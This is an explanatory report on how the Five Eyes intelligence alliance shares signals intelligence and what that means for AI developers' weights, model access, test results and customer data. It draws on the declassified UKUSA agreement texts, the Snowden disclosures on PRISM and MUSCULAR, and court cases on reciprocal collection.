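# Five Eyes intelligence sharing and what it means for information held by AI developers

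## The Five Eyes alliance and what an AI developer has that governments want

The Five Eyes is the intelligence alliance of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Its members share signals intelligence, which comes from intercepting communications and other electronic signals, under the 1946 British-American UKUSA agreement. The alliance now concerns AI developers for two reasons. Their strongest models can find and exploit flaws in software, a skill that signals intelligence agencies prize. Also, an agency that obtains something from a developer in its own country works every day with counterparts in the other four. A developer's home state is the country whose government has primary legal authority over it, usually the one where it is based. For OpenAI and Anthropic, that is the United States.

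### The five agencies

Each member has one national signals intelligence agency. The United States has the National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Department of Defense. According to NSA's *Signals Intelligence (SIGINT) Overview*, the agency collects intelligence from foreign communications, radar and other electronic systems, and serves both civilian officials and military commanders. Britain has the Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ), which provides intelligence, protects information and informs government policy, according to its *About us* page. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) likewise combines interception with network defence, which it runs through its Australian Cyber Security Centre.

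Canada's Communications Security Establishment (CSE) publishes more detail than most. A ministerial briefing, the Government of Canada's *Communications Security Establishment Canada (CSE)* (2025), describes its five-part mandate: foreign signals intelligence, cyber security, defensive cyber operations, "active" operations that disrupt foreign targets, and technical help for police and other federal bodies. According to the briefing, authorised users across the Canadian government and the Five Eyes can read CSE's intelligence reports, so allied access is part of normal distribution. CSE produced 3,976 such reports in the year to March 2026 with a workforce of 4,178, according to its *Communications Security Establishment Annual Report 2025-2026* (2026).

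New Zealand's Government Communications Security Bureau (GCSB) is far smaller. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2025) lists the equivalent of 589 full-time staff and states that intelligence from partners supplements what the bureau collects itself.

All five agencies defend networks as well as intercept signals, which gives them a second reason to care about AI. In June 2026 the heads of their cyber security arms, joined by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), signed the *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026). They expected the most capable (frontier) models to transform both attack and defence, and said that "The timeline is not years, it is months."

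### From Bletchley Park to five members

The partnership began in February 1941, ten months before the United States entered the Second World War, when four American codebreakers visited Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre. As the 

 recounts in *Diary reveals birth of secret UK-US spy pact*, the British told their guests that they had broken Germany's Enigma cipher, and the Americans revealed that they had broken Purple, a Japanese one. The two governments put the relationship on a formal footing in Washington on 5 March 1946. Canada joined in 1948 and Australia and New Zealand in 1956, by the dates in NSA's *Declassified UKUSA Signals Intelligence Agreement Documents Available* (2010). Britain sponsored all three, according to ASD's *Intelligence partnerships*.

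For decades, even heads of government knew little about the Five Eyes alliance. No Australian prime minister saw the agreement until Gough Whitlam insisted on reading it in 1973. *Newly Disclosed NSA Documents Shed Further Light on Five Eyes Alliance* (Kim and Perlin, 2019) quotes David Lange, a former prime minister of New Zealand, as saying he learned from a book how far his country had committed itself. The public could not read the early texts until 2010. Much of the evidence about how the alliance works therefore comes from old declassified papers, leaks and lawsuits, and may not describe current practice.

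The agencies share labour as well as results. The BBC says the NSA and GCHQ divide up targets: GCHQ watches the hackers of Russia's military intelligence service, for example, and told the Americans when it saw them inside the Democratic National Committee's systems during the 2016 election. Staff also work in each other's buildings, either as liaison officers, who represent their own agency, or as "integrees", who take orders from the host agency and do its work.

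The two roles have sometimes blurred. In an undated paper that Kim and Perlin discuss, an NSA liaison officer complained that GCHQ integrees had begun lobbying for their own superiors. The two agencies are close, but each withholds some things from the other. The same officer recorded that the NSA had refused GCHQ a post that would have exposed "certain sensitive operations we do not share".

### Second and third parties

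To each Five Eyes member, the other four are second parties. A third party is a country outside the alliance with a narrower arrangement. According to *Chef's Choice* (Meals, 2018), an internal article from 2003 by the then deputy head of the NSA's signals intelligence directorate, the NSA does not share "across the board" with third parties, but draws up tailored agreements covering specified types of information and capability.

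The NSA's *Approved SIGINT Partners and FAD FY 12 CCP Funding of Partners*, a list for the 2012 fiscal year, names 33 third parties (partners outside the Five Eyes), including Germany, France, Japan, Israel, Saudi Arabia and Pakistan. According to an internal NSA interview that became public in 2014, such countries mostly want American technology, which the NSA supplies as hardware, software or technical solutions in return for regional expertise, language skills and access to signals. This is a precedent for passing technology to allies, but not evidence that the NSA has passed them an AI model.

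### Five kinds of developer information

What an AI developer holds falls into five kinds, and they behave very differently once somebody else has them.

| Kind | What it includes | Can the developer take it back? |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The numbers that a model learns in training | No |
| Access to a running model | Accounts and connections, including to versions without safeguards | Yes, but the recipient keeps earlier outputs |
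| Test results and discovered weaknesses | Capability measurements, ways around safeguards, software flaws that a model has found | No, though a repair can make a weakness useless |
| Research and security secrets | Training methods, unpublished findings, network layouts, keys | Not the research; the developer can change keys and defences |
| Customer and staff communications | Prompts and replies, account records, email | No; the recipient can only delete its copies |

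**Model weights.** A government with a copy of the weights can run the model on its own computers indefinitely, without the developer seeing how it is used. It can also retrain the model, and *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, notes that relatively few training examples are enough to remove safeguards without reducing capabilities. The main practical obstacle is hardware. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a study of export controls and national AI capability, notes that the Chinese developer Moonshot recommends linked groups of 64 or more AI chips for Kimi K3, a large model with public weights. A Five Eyes government could probably meet that requirement, though most hobbyists could not.

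No public record shows these governments passing a developer's weights to one another. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that no theft of weights had been publicly confirmed as of December 2025. The concern is that a copy of the weights would give away a great deal and could not be taken back.

With **access to a running model**, the recipient sends requests to a model on computers that the developer or a cloud company controls. This can still be very valuable. In April 2026 the NSA was using Claude Mythos Preview, according to Axios's *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). Anthropic had restricted the model to around 40 organisations because of its hacking ability. Axios's sources did not know how the NSA was using it, but other organisations mostly used it to look for security holes in their own systems. According to Tom's Hardware's *NSA using Claude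 Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*, the Financial Times later reported that the NSA was using the model offensively, with about half a dozen Anthropic engineers inside the agency to help customise it. A version without safeguards is more useful still, because it will carry out requests that the public version refuses.

A developer can close an account, and its government can press it to do so. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported that in September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government's testing body, until American officials had reviewed them. Britain had its access back by 12 October, according to a Telegraph story relayed by RIA Novosti in *США вернули Британии доступ к новым моделям ИИ от OpenAI и Anthropic* (2026).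 *Sovereign by necessity?* contrasts depending on a service that foreigners operate with having a model that a country can run under its own control.

Closing an account does not undo what the user has already learned. The clearest case is distillation, in which someone sends a model a huge number of queries and trains another model to imitate the answers. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) describes attackers sending millions of queries for this purpose. Defense One (2026) reported that in September the NSA, the FBI and CISA accused several Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens, the fragments of text that models process, from American systems since 2024. There is no public evidence that a Five Eyes government has distilled an ally's model. One could try with only ordinary access, but it would need so many queries that the developer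 might notice.

**Test results and discovered weaknesses.** A government can use capability results to judge what an adversary with a similar model could do, and how soon it needs to prepare. Weaknesses are more directly usable. Some are in the model itself, such as wording that gets past its safeguards. Others are in software that the model has examined, and an agency that learns of one can warn the vendor or use it to break into a foreign network. Knowledge of a software weakness loses most of its value once users install the vendor's fix. Until then, each additional person or agency that learns of it might exploit or leak it. The Five Eyes cyber security chiefs warned in their June statement that AI is shortening the time between discovery and exploitation.

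**Research and security secrets.** A training method can save a recipient years of experiments, and the developer cannot take it back once it is shared. *AI Security Priorities* puts the cost of training a frontier model at hundreds of millions of dollars in computing, data and engineering, which gives some idea of what a shortcut is worth. Security secrets, such as a plan of a developer's defences, matter because they can help a recipient obtain the model's weights. According to the same agenda, even advanced hardware protection for weights depends on dozens of components, and a breach of any one can expose the weights. The developer can rebuild its defences, though, if it learns that the plan has been shared.

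**Customer and staff communications.** This is the closest of the five kinds to what signals intelligence agencies have always gathered. Prompts can reveal what a foreign ministry is drafting or which product a company is designing. Staff email can show who has access to the weights and who might be open to recruitment or pressure. A recipient can delete such material or mask the names in it, but the developer cannot verify that it has done so.

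### Three routes to the home state

The simplest route is for a developer to supply a government voluntarily, by selling it access or submitting a model for testing before release. A developer can refuse, but it may face considerable pressure to agree and consequences if it doesn't. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for "all lawful purposes" without exceptions for mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the administration then labelled the company a supply chain risk. Tom's Hardware also describes a later executive order that asks developers to volunteer their leading models to the government 30 days before anyone else gets them. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by July 2026 the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

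Legal compulsion is the second route. In the United States the best-known power is Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets the government obtain foreigners' communications from American providers under a programme that a court supervises. PolicyRisk's *Signals Intelligence (SIGINT)*, an unsigned reference page, lists it alongside individual court orders and Executive Order 12333, a presidential order that governs collection abroad without any court. Section 702 bears mainly on customer communications and is a poor fit for weights, because they are not a message between two people. Other members have their own powers. The GCSB, for example, can seek help from network operators and service providers in carrying out its authorisations.

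The third is covert collection, where an agency takes information without the developer's knowledge. Canadian law openly allows this, and CSE says that it acquires foreign intelligence "covertly or otherwise". The rules are strictest, though, when the target is a domestic company. The NSA's overview counts any corporation incorporated in the United States as a "U.S. person", and Executive Order 12333 lets the agency collect, keep or pass on information about U.S. persons only under procedures that the Attorney General has approved. CSE may not direct its activities at Canadians or at anyone in Canada. The NSA also says that it may not ask others to do what it is forbidden to do itself, but that rule doesn't cover what an ally might collect on its own initiative.

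Whichever route an item takes, it matters which body within a government holds it, as well as which government. Axios reported in *CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) that in April 2026 CISA, the agency responsible for civilian cyber defence, had no access to Mythos Preview while other parts of the US government were using it. Britain's signals intelligence staff said that they had access through AISI, and there was no sign that the NSA had passed it to them.

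## What the UKUSA agreement obliges the partners to share

The published versions of the UKUSA agreement oblige the NSA and GCHQ to exchange almost everything they get by intercepting foreign communications, along with their methods for doing so. American and British companies do not count as foreign, so most of what a developer gives its own government falls outside that duty. The main exception would be a model that an agency uses on its intercepts. No clause stops the partners from sharing more than the agreement requires.

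### The terms of 1946

The two sides had largely settled the terms four months before they signed. On 1 November 1945 they approved a draft of twelve clauses, the Army-Navy Communication Intelligence Board's *British-U.S. Communication Intelligence Agreement* (1945). The parties were two committees that oversaw codebreaking, the Army-Navy board for the United States and the London Signal Intelligence Board (LSIB) for Britain. Clause 2 limits the agreement to communications intelligence, meaning information derived from other nations' communications. It also commits the agencies to exchange other material that helps with the technical work, called "collateral material", as long as this does not harm national interests.

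Clause 3 contains the central duty. The parties exchange the products of six operations on foreign communications:

1. collecting traffic, which means intercepted messages;
2. acquiring documents and equipment used for communications;
3. traffic analysis, which draws conclusions from call signs, networks and procedures without reading the messages;
4. cryptanalysis, or codebreaking;
5. decryption and translation;
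6. acquiring information about how foreign communications organisations work, including their practices and equipment.

This exchange is "unrestricted" on all work unless one party asks to exclude something and the other agrees, so neither can withhold a category of intercepts on its own. Both declared that they would keep exclusions to an "absolute minimum".

Clause 4 extends the exchange to methods and techniques, but the duty to share them is weaker. Either party may withhold a method when its "special interests" require, without the other's consent. It must notify the other party and describe the method well enough, in its own judgment, to convey the method's significance.

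The draft forbids either party to reveal the agreement's existence "to any third party whatever". GCHQ did not officially acknowledge the agreement until 2006, according to Newsday's *Details of Cold War intelligence pact published*. Each party must also get the other's consent before taking any action with a third party on communications intelligence, and must share the results.

A separate clause bars either board from letting information from intercepts reach anyone, in government or the private sector, who will exploit it commercially, unless the other board consents in that instance. When the negotiators argued about this in October 1945, Sir Edward Travis, who led the British codebreakers, said that any British work on commercial traffic would be part of a broader effort against future military and political enemies. Commodore Inglis, on the American side, was mainly worried about who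 would receive the resulting economic information.

This clause gives AI developers some protection. If the NSA gave GCHQ an intercepted message that described an American developer's training methods, GCHQ could not pass it to a British competitor without American consent. But the clause restricts only what happens to information after it is collected. The right to object also belongs to the US government rather than the developer, which would probably never learn of the proposed transfer.

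### Whose communications count as foreign

A footnote to the 1945 draft defines "foreign communications" as those of a foreign country's government, armed forces, parties and agencies, and of anyone acting for them. It also includes a class of other communications that may contain information of military, political or economic value. The NSA blacked out the words identifying this class when it released the document.

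The agreement defines a "foreign country" as any country, whether or not the United States or Britain recognises its government, "excluding only" the United States, the British Commonwealth and the British Empire. Mr Justice Burton, a British judge, gave the same exclusions when he described the signed agreement in a surveillance case in the mid-2010s. A developer based in any of the five member states is therefore not in a "foreign country" under the agreement.

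Read literally, the exclusion also covers a company in India, because it applies to the whole Commonwealth. The agencies are unlikely to apply the definition that way today. Even in the 1950s they treated only Canada, Australia and New Zealand as collaborating Commonwealth countries, and the revised agreement left the definition of "British Commonwealth" blank for the British board to fill in.

### The 1956 revision and its appendices

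By October 1956 representatives of the NSA and GCHQ had "informally agreed" a new version, which appears in LSIB's *UKUSA Agreement* (1955), but the two boards had yet to approve it formally. According to the covering letter, a new first paragraph committed the United States and the United Kingdom "as a whole", and not just the organisations with seats on the boards. The agreement still covered only communications intelligence, which does not include tests of AI models. Those tests would therefore fall outside it even if the new wording extended to a civilian body such as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that runs them.

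The revision defines communications intelligence as what results from "the interception and study" of foreign communications, mostly those sent by wire or radio but also selected messages sent by other means. It excludes press reports and public broadcasts. A company that hands a file to a government has not had its communications intercepted, so this definition supports the view that voluntary disclosures fall outside the duty to share.

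The definition of foreign communications also changed, and this change matters more to a developer's customers. The definition now expressly included communications "originated by nationals of a foreign country" that might contain information of value, so the writer no longer needed any connection to a government. Part of this definition is also still blacked out.

Appendix C explains how the exchange works day to day. Each agency gives the other all its raw traffic, finished intelligence and technical material "continuously, currently, and without request". GCHQ is therefore owed an NSA intercept even if it doesn't know the NSA has it. The agencies also tell each other about their present and planned activities, priorities and facilities.

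Under Appendix I, liaison officers normally have unrestricted access to the parts of the host agency that produce communications intelligence, except areas containing material that the host does not exchange. If those terms still apply, a British liaison officer at the NSA could learn that analysts were using an AI model, and roughly what it did for them, without anyone deciding to share the model.

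Canada, Australia and New Zealand had weaker rights. LSIB recorded in Appendix J that neither the NSA nor GCHQ would pass them the other's intelligence without the other's consent, except as the two might agree from time to time. The three countries received technical material only if the director of the NSA or GCHQ judged it relevant to their agencies' tasks. Australia's agency at the time was a joint British, Australian and New Zealand organisation under GCHQ's technical control. It exchanged material directly with the NSA on tasks that the NSA selected, and either agency could withhold items at its discretion. The near-automatic exchange in the published text is therefore between the United States and Britain, and these documents don't support treating all five countries as equal recipients.

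The released appendices from after 1956 deal mostly with handling. NSA's *UKUSA Agreement Release* lists new rules from 1959 and 1960 on security, on sorting intelligence into categories and on operations in exposed areas. It also lists a February 1961 version of the principles for working with Commonwealth countries and a companion document of the same date covering Australia and New Zealand. An October 1959 annexure in the release governs information about communications intelligence, not the intelligence itself. Such rules could plausibly apply to the fact that an agency uses a particular company's model, even though the model came from an ordinary supplier.

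### The 1961 General Security Agreement

Some of these later papers are public because the campaign group Privacy International and a Yale Law School clinic sued the NSA, the State Department and two other US bodies under the Freedom of Information Act in July 2017. Privacy International's *Newly Disclosed Documents on the Five Eyes Alliance* (2018) describes the documents they obtained: UKUSA appendices from 1956 to 1961, papers on the joint American-Australian base at Pine Gap, and the 1961 General Security Agreement between the United States and the United Kingdom. The British government had told Parliament in 2000 that this last agreement was still classified.

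The General Security Agreement leaves each government free to decide what to share. It covers any classified information that one gives the other through official channels, so unlike the UKUSA agreement it could apply to a classified report on an AI model. The recipient must give the information roughly the same protection as the supplier does, use it only for the stated purpose, and get the supplier's approval before releasing it to a third government. The approval requirement is an early form of originator control.

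In the letter proposing these terms, the Americans also asked each recipient to respect "private rights, such as patents, copyrights, or trade secrets". No other provision in the published texts comes closer to protecting a developer's research. But the promise is between governments, so a company has no obvious way to enforce it. It is also missing from the shorter version of the disclosure rule that Privacy International quotes from the agreement's annex on security procedures.

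Another annex covers contractors, including developers that do classified work. Classified material normally passes between governments, but each government may send its own material directly to certain firms on its territory that are owned or controlled from the other country. The firm needs a security clearance that both governments recognise, and the material must be releasable under the sender's disclosure policy. Google DeepMind, a London developer with an American owner, would be eligible for this route if it held the clearance. Privacy International points out that the annex does not limit the types of classified information that contractors may receive.

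### Applying the definitions to AI developers

If an American developer lends CAISI a model to test before release, the agreement does not require the United States to share the model, because it is not a foreign communication and nobody intercepted it. The test results are exempt for the same reason. If CAISI's testers find a flaw in widely used software, they do not have to tell GCHQ under the agreement.

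The answer is less clear if the NSA gets the model and uses it to translate or decrypt intercepts. Whether a method is covered depends on the operation it serves, regardless of the tool supplier's nationality. LSIB's text defines technical material to include data on methods used to produce communications intelligence and on equipment "as used in" that work. Appendix C covers technical material that an agency has "acquired" or produced. On a fair reading, the NSA would have to give GCHQ information about how it uses the model, even though an American company had supplied the model voluntarily.

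That still falls well short of a duty to hand over the weights. The NSA could withhold the method by notifying GCHQ. The agreement also leaves the agencies to arrange each transfer of a device, by "gift, loan, sale, rental or rendering available". Giving an ally an account on a running model could reasonably be described as "rendering available". Even if the first agency can use a device without paying royalties, the second may have to pay them. The agreement dates from an era of cipher machines, and nobody outside the agencies knows whether they would apply these terms to software.

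Emails between an American developer and a foreign customer are much closer to what the agreement was written to cover. If a German carmaker writes to the developer about its plans, the message originates with a foreign national and may contain information of value. The NSA must share the message once it has collected it. The developer's reply originates with an American company and, on a strict reading, is not a foreign communication. A collected thread would usually contain both messages, and the public definitions include no rule for separating them.

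Whether a message counts depends on which customer sent it. A message from the German foreign ministry would have counted even under the 1945 definition, but one from a Canadian bank would not count under either version. The agreement does not oblige the NSA to collect any of these messages. It is also uncertain whether obtaining an email from a provider under a court-supervised order counts as "collection of traffic", a phrase the negotiators chose when collection meant using radio receivers and cables.

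A British developer's research files seem the least exposed to sharing under the agreement, because they are stored on a British company's servers rather than sent as messages. If the developer gives some of them to AISI, the agreement does not oblige Britain to pass them to the United States.

Theft could change that, for example if Chinese intelligence officers stole a British developer's files and GCHQ intercepted them on their way to Beijing. The files would then be part of a foreign government's communications, so GCHQ would have to give the NSA a copy unless the NSA agreed to an exclusion. The duty depends on whose communications are intercepted, and there is no exception for a British company's secrets contained in them. Likewise, the NSA would have to give GCHQ a copy if it intercepted an American developer's stolen files. This is an inference from the agreement's text, and no public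 record describes such a case.

### How far the "not foreign" reading goes

These cases partly support the claim that the duty to exchange doesn't cover what a company in a member state hands over voluntarily. For the company's property, test results and correspondence, the claim is consistent with both definitions, because the company isn't foreign and nobody has intercepted anything. The claim fails, or at least becomes doubtful, once an agency uses what the company supplied as a tool for producing communications intelligence. The clause on collateral material adds to the doubt, since it covers anything that helps with the technical work, wherever it came from. A government reluctant to share could invoke the exception for national interests.

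A bigger difficulty is that the text is seventy years old. The NSA said in 2010 that the agreement "continues to serve as the foundation" for cooperation, but the definitions may have changed. Privacy International had still not seen the current text in April 2018. Even the General Security Agreement has changed, with amendments in 1983 and 1984 and a new arrangement between the two defence departments in 2003.

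The agencies also built in ways to change the terms quietly. LSIB's *Amendment No. 4 to the Appendices to the UKUSA Agreement* (1955) let the directors of the NSA and GCHQ revise several appendices on their own, within the spirit of existing policy. In 1956 their representatives decided to keep recording technical agreements in letters and signals rather than "over-formalise" them. Any current understanding about AI models, if one exists, might therefore be a letter between two directors rather than a new clause that litigants could easily identify.

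The partners appear to share more than the UKUSA agreement requires, judging by what is known of their practice outside it. In a 1950 policy statement, which the U.S. State Department has published, the American and British governments favoured a "full and frank interchange" of classified military information and resumed sharing across the whole field of guided missiles. Either government could exempt a newly developed field by notifying the other. The statement is a closer precedent for AI than anything in the UKUSA text because it concerns advanced technology in general, including technology that private firms build. *Agreements to Enhance U.S., British Forces Interoperability* (Banusiewicz, 2006) reports that a later agreement let cleared American and British staff use the same computer network for military and intelligence information.

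According to Burton's judgment, the British government told the court that material from foreign governments made up a significant proportion of its intelligence on terrorists, organised criminals and other threats. Burton also noted that an email between two British addresses may pass through the United States. British communications can therefore be among those the United States collects, even though the 1946 agreement does not count them as foreign.

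None of this breaches the agreement. It defines what the partners *must* exchange, and no clause in the published versions prohibits them from exchanging anything else, or even from spying on each other's companies. The NSA has supplied technology to third parties, which have no right to it under the UKUSA agreement. The partners can also share less in practice than the text sets out, as when the NSA refused GCHQ a post that would have exposed operations the NSA did not share.

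A developer that lends its government a model can reasonably say that the published agreement doesn't require the government to share it with the other partners, but can't infer that the government won't. The government is free to decide whether to share most of what developers give it, and its decision will depend on its other laws, its promises to the developer and what it wants from its allies.

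## How joint and reciprocal collection reach company data

British intelligence has obtained data held by American internet companies through standing arrangements, without a separate decision to hand over each item. Documents that Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, disclosed in 2013 describe two main methods. Under PRISM, the US government ordered companies to supply communications, and GCHQ staff could use the results. Under MUSCULAR, the NSA and GCHQ jointly tapped the private cables between company data centres. Both programmes collected customers' messages and files. There is no public case of either programme capturing an AI model's weights.

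### GCHQ's use of PRISM

PRISM operated under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. Goitein (2026), in *Testimony of Elizabeth Goitein*, a statement to the US Senate by a critic of the law at the Brennan Center for Justice, describes how it works:

1. Once a year, the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence certify the broad categories of intelligence they want. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court reviews the certification and the handling rules, but has no role in approving individual targets.
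2. The government chooses a foreigner abroad and a "selector" that the person uses, such as an email address.
3. It sends the selector to an American provider, which must turn over any communications to or from it.
4. The agencies store what they receive, generally for at least five years, and search it.

GCHQ could ask the Americans for intelligence on selectors of its own, and some of its staff could use the PRISM system directly. The Intercept (2014) reported that GCHQ had some access from at least June 2010 to PRISM, which drew on data from nine companies, including Google, Microsoft, Apple and Facebook. GCHQ produced 197 intelligence reports from the data in the year to May 2012, 137% more than the year before, according to HuffPost UK's *Prism Used By GCHQ To Gather UK Information From Internet Companies*.

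For the 2012 London Olympics, an arrangement called Olympic Option widened access to PRISM so that at least 100 GCHQ staff could use it throughout the Games. In six days that May, GCHQ received 11,431 "cuts of traffic", the NSA's term for extracts from intercepted communications. That is about 1,900 a day, too many for officials to have debated the release of each one.

GCHQ wanted to keep this kind of access. In an April 2013 memo published by The Intercept, the NSA wrote that "unsupervised access" to Section 702 data remained on GCHQ's "wish list". A narrower deal for supervised access was awaiting GCHQ's signature. The documents don't show whether the NSA granted the broader request or what supervision involved. The memo was marked NOFORN, which bars release to any foreigner, so it was not to be shared with GCHQ.

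In June 2013 Google, Facebook, Apple and others denied giving the US government direct access to their servers and said they complied only with lawful demands. Their statements are compatible with the process Goitein describes, in which the provider receives an American order and answers it. The provider has no part in what happens afterwards, so a company could check every order carefully and still not know that British analysts were reading the results.

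The NSA told The Intercept that it could share such material only under minimisation procedures approved by the court. Minimisation means removing or masking information about protected persons. These procedures protect Americans but give much less protection to a German or Brazilian customer of an American company.

### MUSCULAR and the links between data centres

MUSCULAR, unlike PRISM, did not need the companies' compelled help. Barton Gellman and Ashkan Soltani described it in the Washington Post in October 2013, using NSA documents and slides. Google and Yahoo kept copies of customers' data in several countries and moved it between data centres over private or leased fibre-optic cables. The companies encrypted traffic between customers and their front-end servers, but much of the traffic on their internal links was unencrypted.

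The NSA and GCHQ copied data flows from those links at an interception point outside the United States, with help from a telecommunications operator unnamed in the documents. GCHQ fed the traffic into a temporary store that held three to five days of data. NSA software then decoded the companies' internal data formats and filtered the contents, keeping what analysts wanted and discarding bulk material such as the traffic of Google's web crawler. In the 30 days before 9 January 2013, the collectors sent more than 181 million new records to NSA headquarters. These included metadata, such as who had emailed whom, and content, such as text, audio and video.

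Because the collection took place abroad, Executive Order 12333 governed the NSA's part of it, and the agency did not need a Section 702 certification. GCHQ and the NSA both helped collect the same stream, so neither had to wait for the other to pass material on.

Google's chief legal officer, David Drummond, said the company was outraged and had not given any government access to its systems. Yahoo said it had not given the NSA access to its data centres. The NSA denied using foreign collection to get around American law but did not dispute that it collected abroad.

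Google and Yahoo responded with encryption. Google had already started encrypting the links between its data centres and sped up the work in 2013. Yahoo announced the same step that November and said the following spring that it had finished. An agency that taps an encrypted link gets scrambled data, and to read it, the agency needs the keys, a flaw in the encryption, or access to a computer at one end.

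Encryption between data centres doesn't protect data from an order served on the company, because the company holds the keys. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), an article by the privacy group anoni.net, points out that a provider can't hand over end-to-end encrypted content that it is unable to decrypt. Chatbots rarely have this protection, because a developer's servers normally have to read a prompt to answer it. The developer can therefore usually produce a readable copy for as long as it keeps one.

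### Shared databases, embedded staff and unequal access

Britain supplied data to the Americans on a similar scale. Statewatch's *GCHQ taps fibre-optic cables for secret access to world's communications* reproduces part of a Guardian report on GCHQ's Tempora programme. According to the Guardian, GCHQ intercepted the cables that carry international phone and internet traffic and shared what it collected with the NSA. The Guardian also reported that by May 2012 about 300 GCHQ analysts and 250 from the NSA were working through the material.

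An agency chooses the recipients of each report it sends, but when it gives an ally's analysts access to a database, it decides once and the analysts then choose what to search for. Rules can still restrict which records they see or require a reason for each search, but a customer's message can reach an ally simply because it matches a query. During the Olympics, the NSA also sent GCHQ large volumes of metadata from GHOSTMACHINE, a cloud database that held hundreds of billions of entries, according to The Intercept.

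Embedded staff, called integrees, can have the same effect without a database crossing a border. A British integree at the NSA reads whatever the job requires on American systems, so formally nothing has been transferred to Britain. The integree isn't free to send the material home, but eventually returns there knowing what the NSA can collect and which companies' data has been useful. A developer that briefs the NSA may therefore have British or Australian staff in the room unless the meeting is closed to them.

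The partners do not have equal access, however. Intelligence staff interviewed by the New Zealand journalist Nicky Hager for *Secret Power* (1996), a book about the GCSB, described computers at each interception station that searched traffic for lists of keywords. New Zealand's stations held some lists from the larger allies, and the system sent matching messages straight to those allies. New Zealand's analysts did not know what the stations were collecting for other countries. In return for this collection, they received tightly controlled access to a few parts of the wider system.

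Hager's account is thirty years old, and later documents suggest a closer exchange. An NSA paper from April 2013, also among Snowden's files, recorded that the agency gave New Zealand raw traffic as well as finished reports, provided technical advice and lent it equipment. Still, the earlier arrangement is a reason not to assume that all five members can search everything. It also shows that a small member can pass on data that its own staff never see.

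### Reciprocal collection and the American law firm

In reciprocal collection, one partner gives another information that the recipient is not allowed to collect itself. The concern is that each country protects its own people and companies from its own agency but gives foreign people and companies much weaker protection. If the NSA cannot target an American developer, an ally might be able to do so and share the results.

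Most of the five countries restrict when their agencies can ask an ally to collect something the agencies themselves are forbidden to collect. The law treats it differently when an ally collects the material for its own reasons and then offers it, as happened in the best-known case involving an American company.

James Risen and Laura Poitras reported in the New York Times in February 2014 that ASD, the Australian agency, had monitored trade talks between Indonesia and the United States. They drew on an NSA bulletin written a year earlier. The targets were Indonesian officials, who were communicating with an American law firm that advised their government. The bulletin didn't name the firm, but the Times noted that Mayer Brown, based in Chicago, was then representing Indonesia in trade disputes over clove cigarettes and shrimp.

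The Australians told the NSA's liaison office in Canberra what they were doing and offered to share the results. They warned that the material might include communications covered by legal privilege, which protects a client's exchanges with a lawyer. The liaison office asked the NSA's lawyers for guidance on the Australians' behalf. The bulletin reported that the Australians had continued to cover the talks and had given American customers useful intelligence, but it did not include the lawyers' guidance.

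The case shows that being American didn't keep the firm's communications out of an ally's collection. It doesn't prove that the NSA arranged the interception to get around its own rules. The Australians had a foreign target and no obvious need for an American request, and the NSA's lawyers may have required them to remove some of the material. An AI developer is in a similar position whenever its customer is a foreign government. If an Australian analyst monitors the emails of an Indonesian ministry that is negotiating to buy a model, those emails will include the developer's prices, technical answers and security promises.

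A Canadian case provides clearer evidence of an agency seeking allied help without authorisation. In 2013 Justice Richard Mosley of the Federal Court found that the Canadian Security Intelligence Service had obtained warrants to monitor Canadians abroad without telling the court that it planned to ask Five Eyes partners to help. He ruled that the warrants did not authorise those requests and that the service had breached its duty to be candid with the court. An appeal court upheld the decision the following year. The targets were individuals under investigation, so the case is not direct evidence about companies, but it shows that an agency can use allied collection to go beyond what its own court believes it has approved.

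Partners can also agree to relax protections for each other's citizens. The Guardian reported in November 2013 that Britain had agreed in 2007 to let the NSA keep and analyse Britons' phone numbers, email addresses and internet addresses that it had collected incidentally. Before then, the NSA had to remove most of them.

### Legal bars on asking an ally

Section 2.12 of Executive Order 12333 bars the NSA from asking others to do what it may not do itself. For example, an NSA officer may not ask GCHQ to target an American developer that the NSA could not target. The section does not bar the NSA from receiving what GCHQ has already collected. Other rules govern whether the NSA may keep that material, and agencies have sometimes broken such rules.

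In Britain, section 9 of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 also bars an agency from asking a foreign authority to intercept the communications of someone it believes to be in the British Islands, unless it holds a warrant covering that person. Because the restriction depends on the person's location, it would not cover a British developer's engineer on secondment in California, though other safeguards might still apply. A code of practice separately covers requests for unanalysed intercepts.

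These rules are more detailed than those in force when Snowden's documents appeared. The *Statement on GCHQ's Alleged Interception of Communications under the US PRISM Programme*, published by the Intelligence and Security Committee of Parliament in July 2013, rejected the allegation that GCHQ had used PRISM to circumvent British law. The committee had examined lists of targets, selectors and warrants, and a sample of intelligence reports. It found that a minister had already signed an interception warrant in every case where GCHQ sought information from the United States. It also questioned whether the existing legislation, which was written in general terms, was still adequate.

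A year later, the government disclosed in a legal challenge by Liberty, Privacy International, Amnesty International and others that a warrant was not always legally necessary. According to the document quoted in The Week's *GCHQ admits that it views data without a warrant*, the agencies could sometimes seek unanalysed intercepts from a foreign government without one. Both statements can be true, because GCHQ may have held a warrant each time the committee checked, even if the law did not always require it.

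According to IBTimes UK's *UK Government Admits GCHQ Has Secret Warrantless Surveillance 'Arrangements'*, campaigners drew the much broader conclusion that GCHQ had almost limitless access to a vast searchable database compiled by the NSA and other partners. The admission alone doesn't establish that, because it concerned what the law allowed and gave no figures for how often GCHQ had acted without a warrant.

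### Liberty v GCHQ

*Liberty v GCHQ* went to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, the British court that hears complaints about the intelligence agencies. The central question was whether the rules for receiving American intercepts were clear enough to satisfy the European Convention on Human Rights, which allows interference with private life only "in accordance with the law". The government had kept many of the rules secret.

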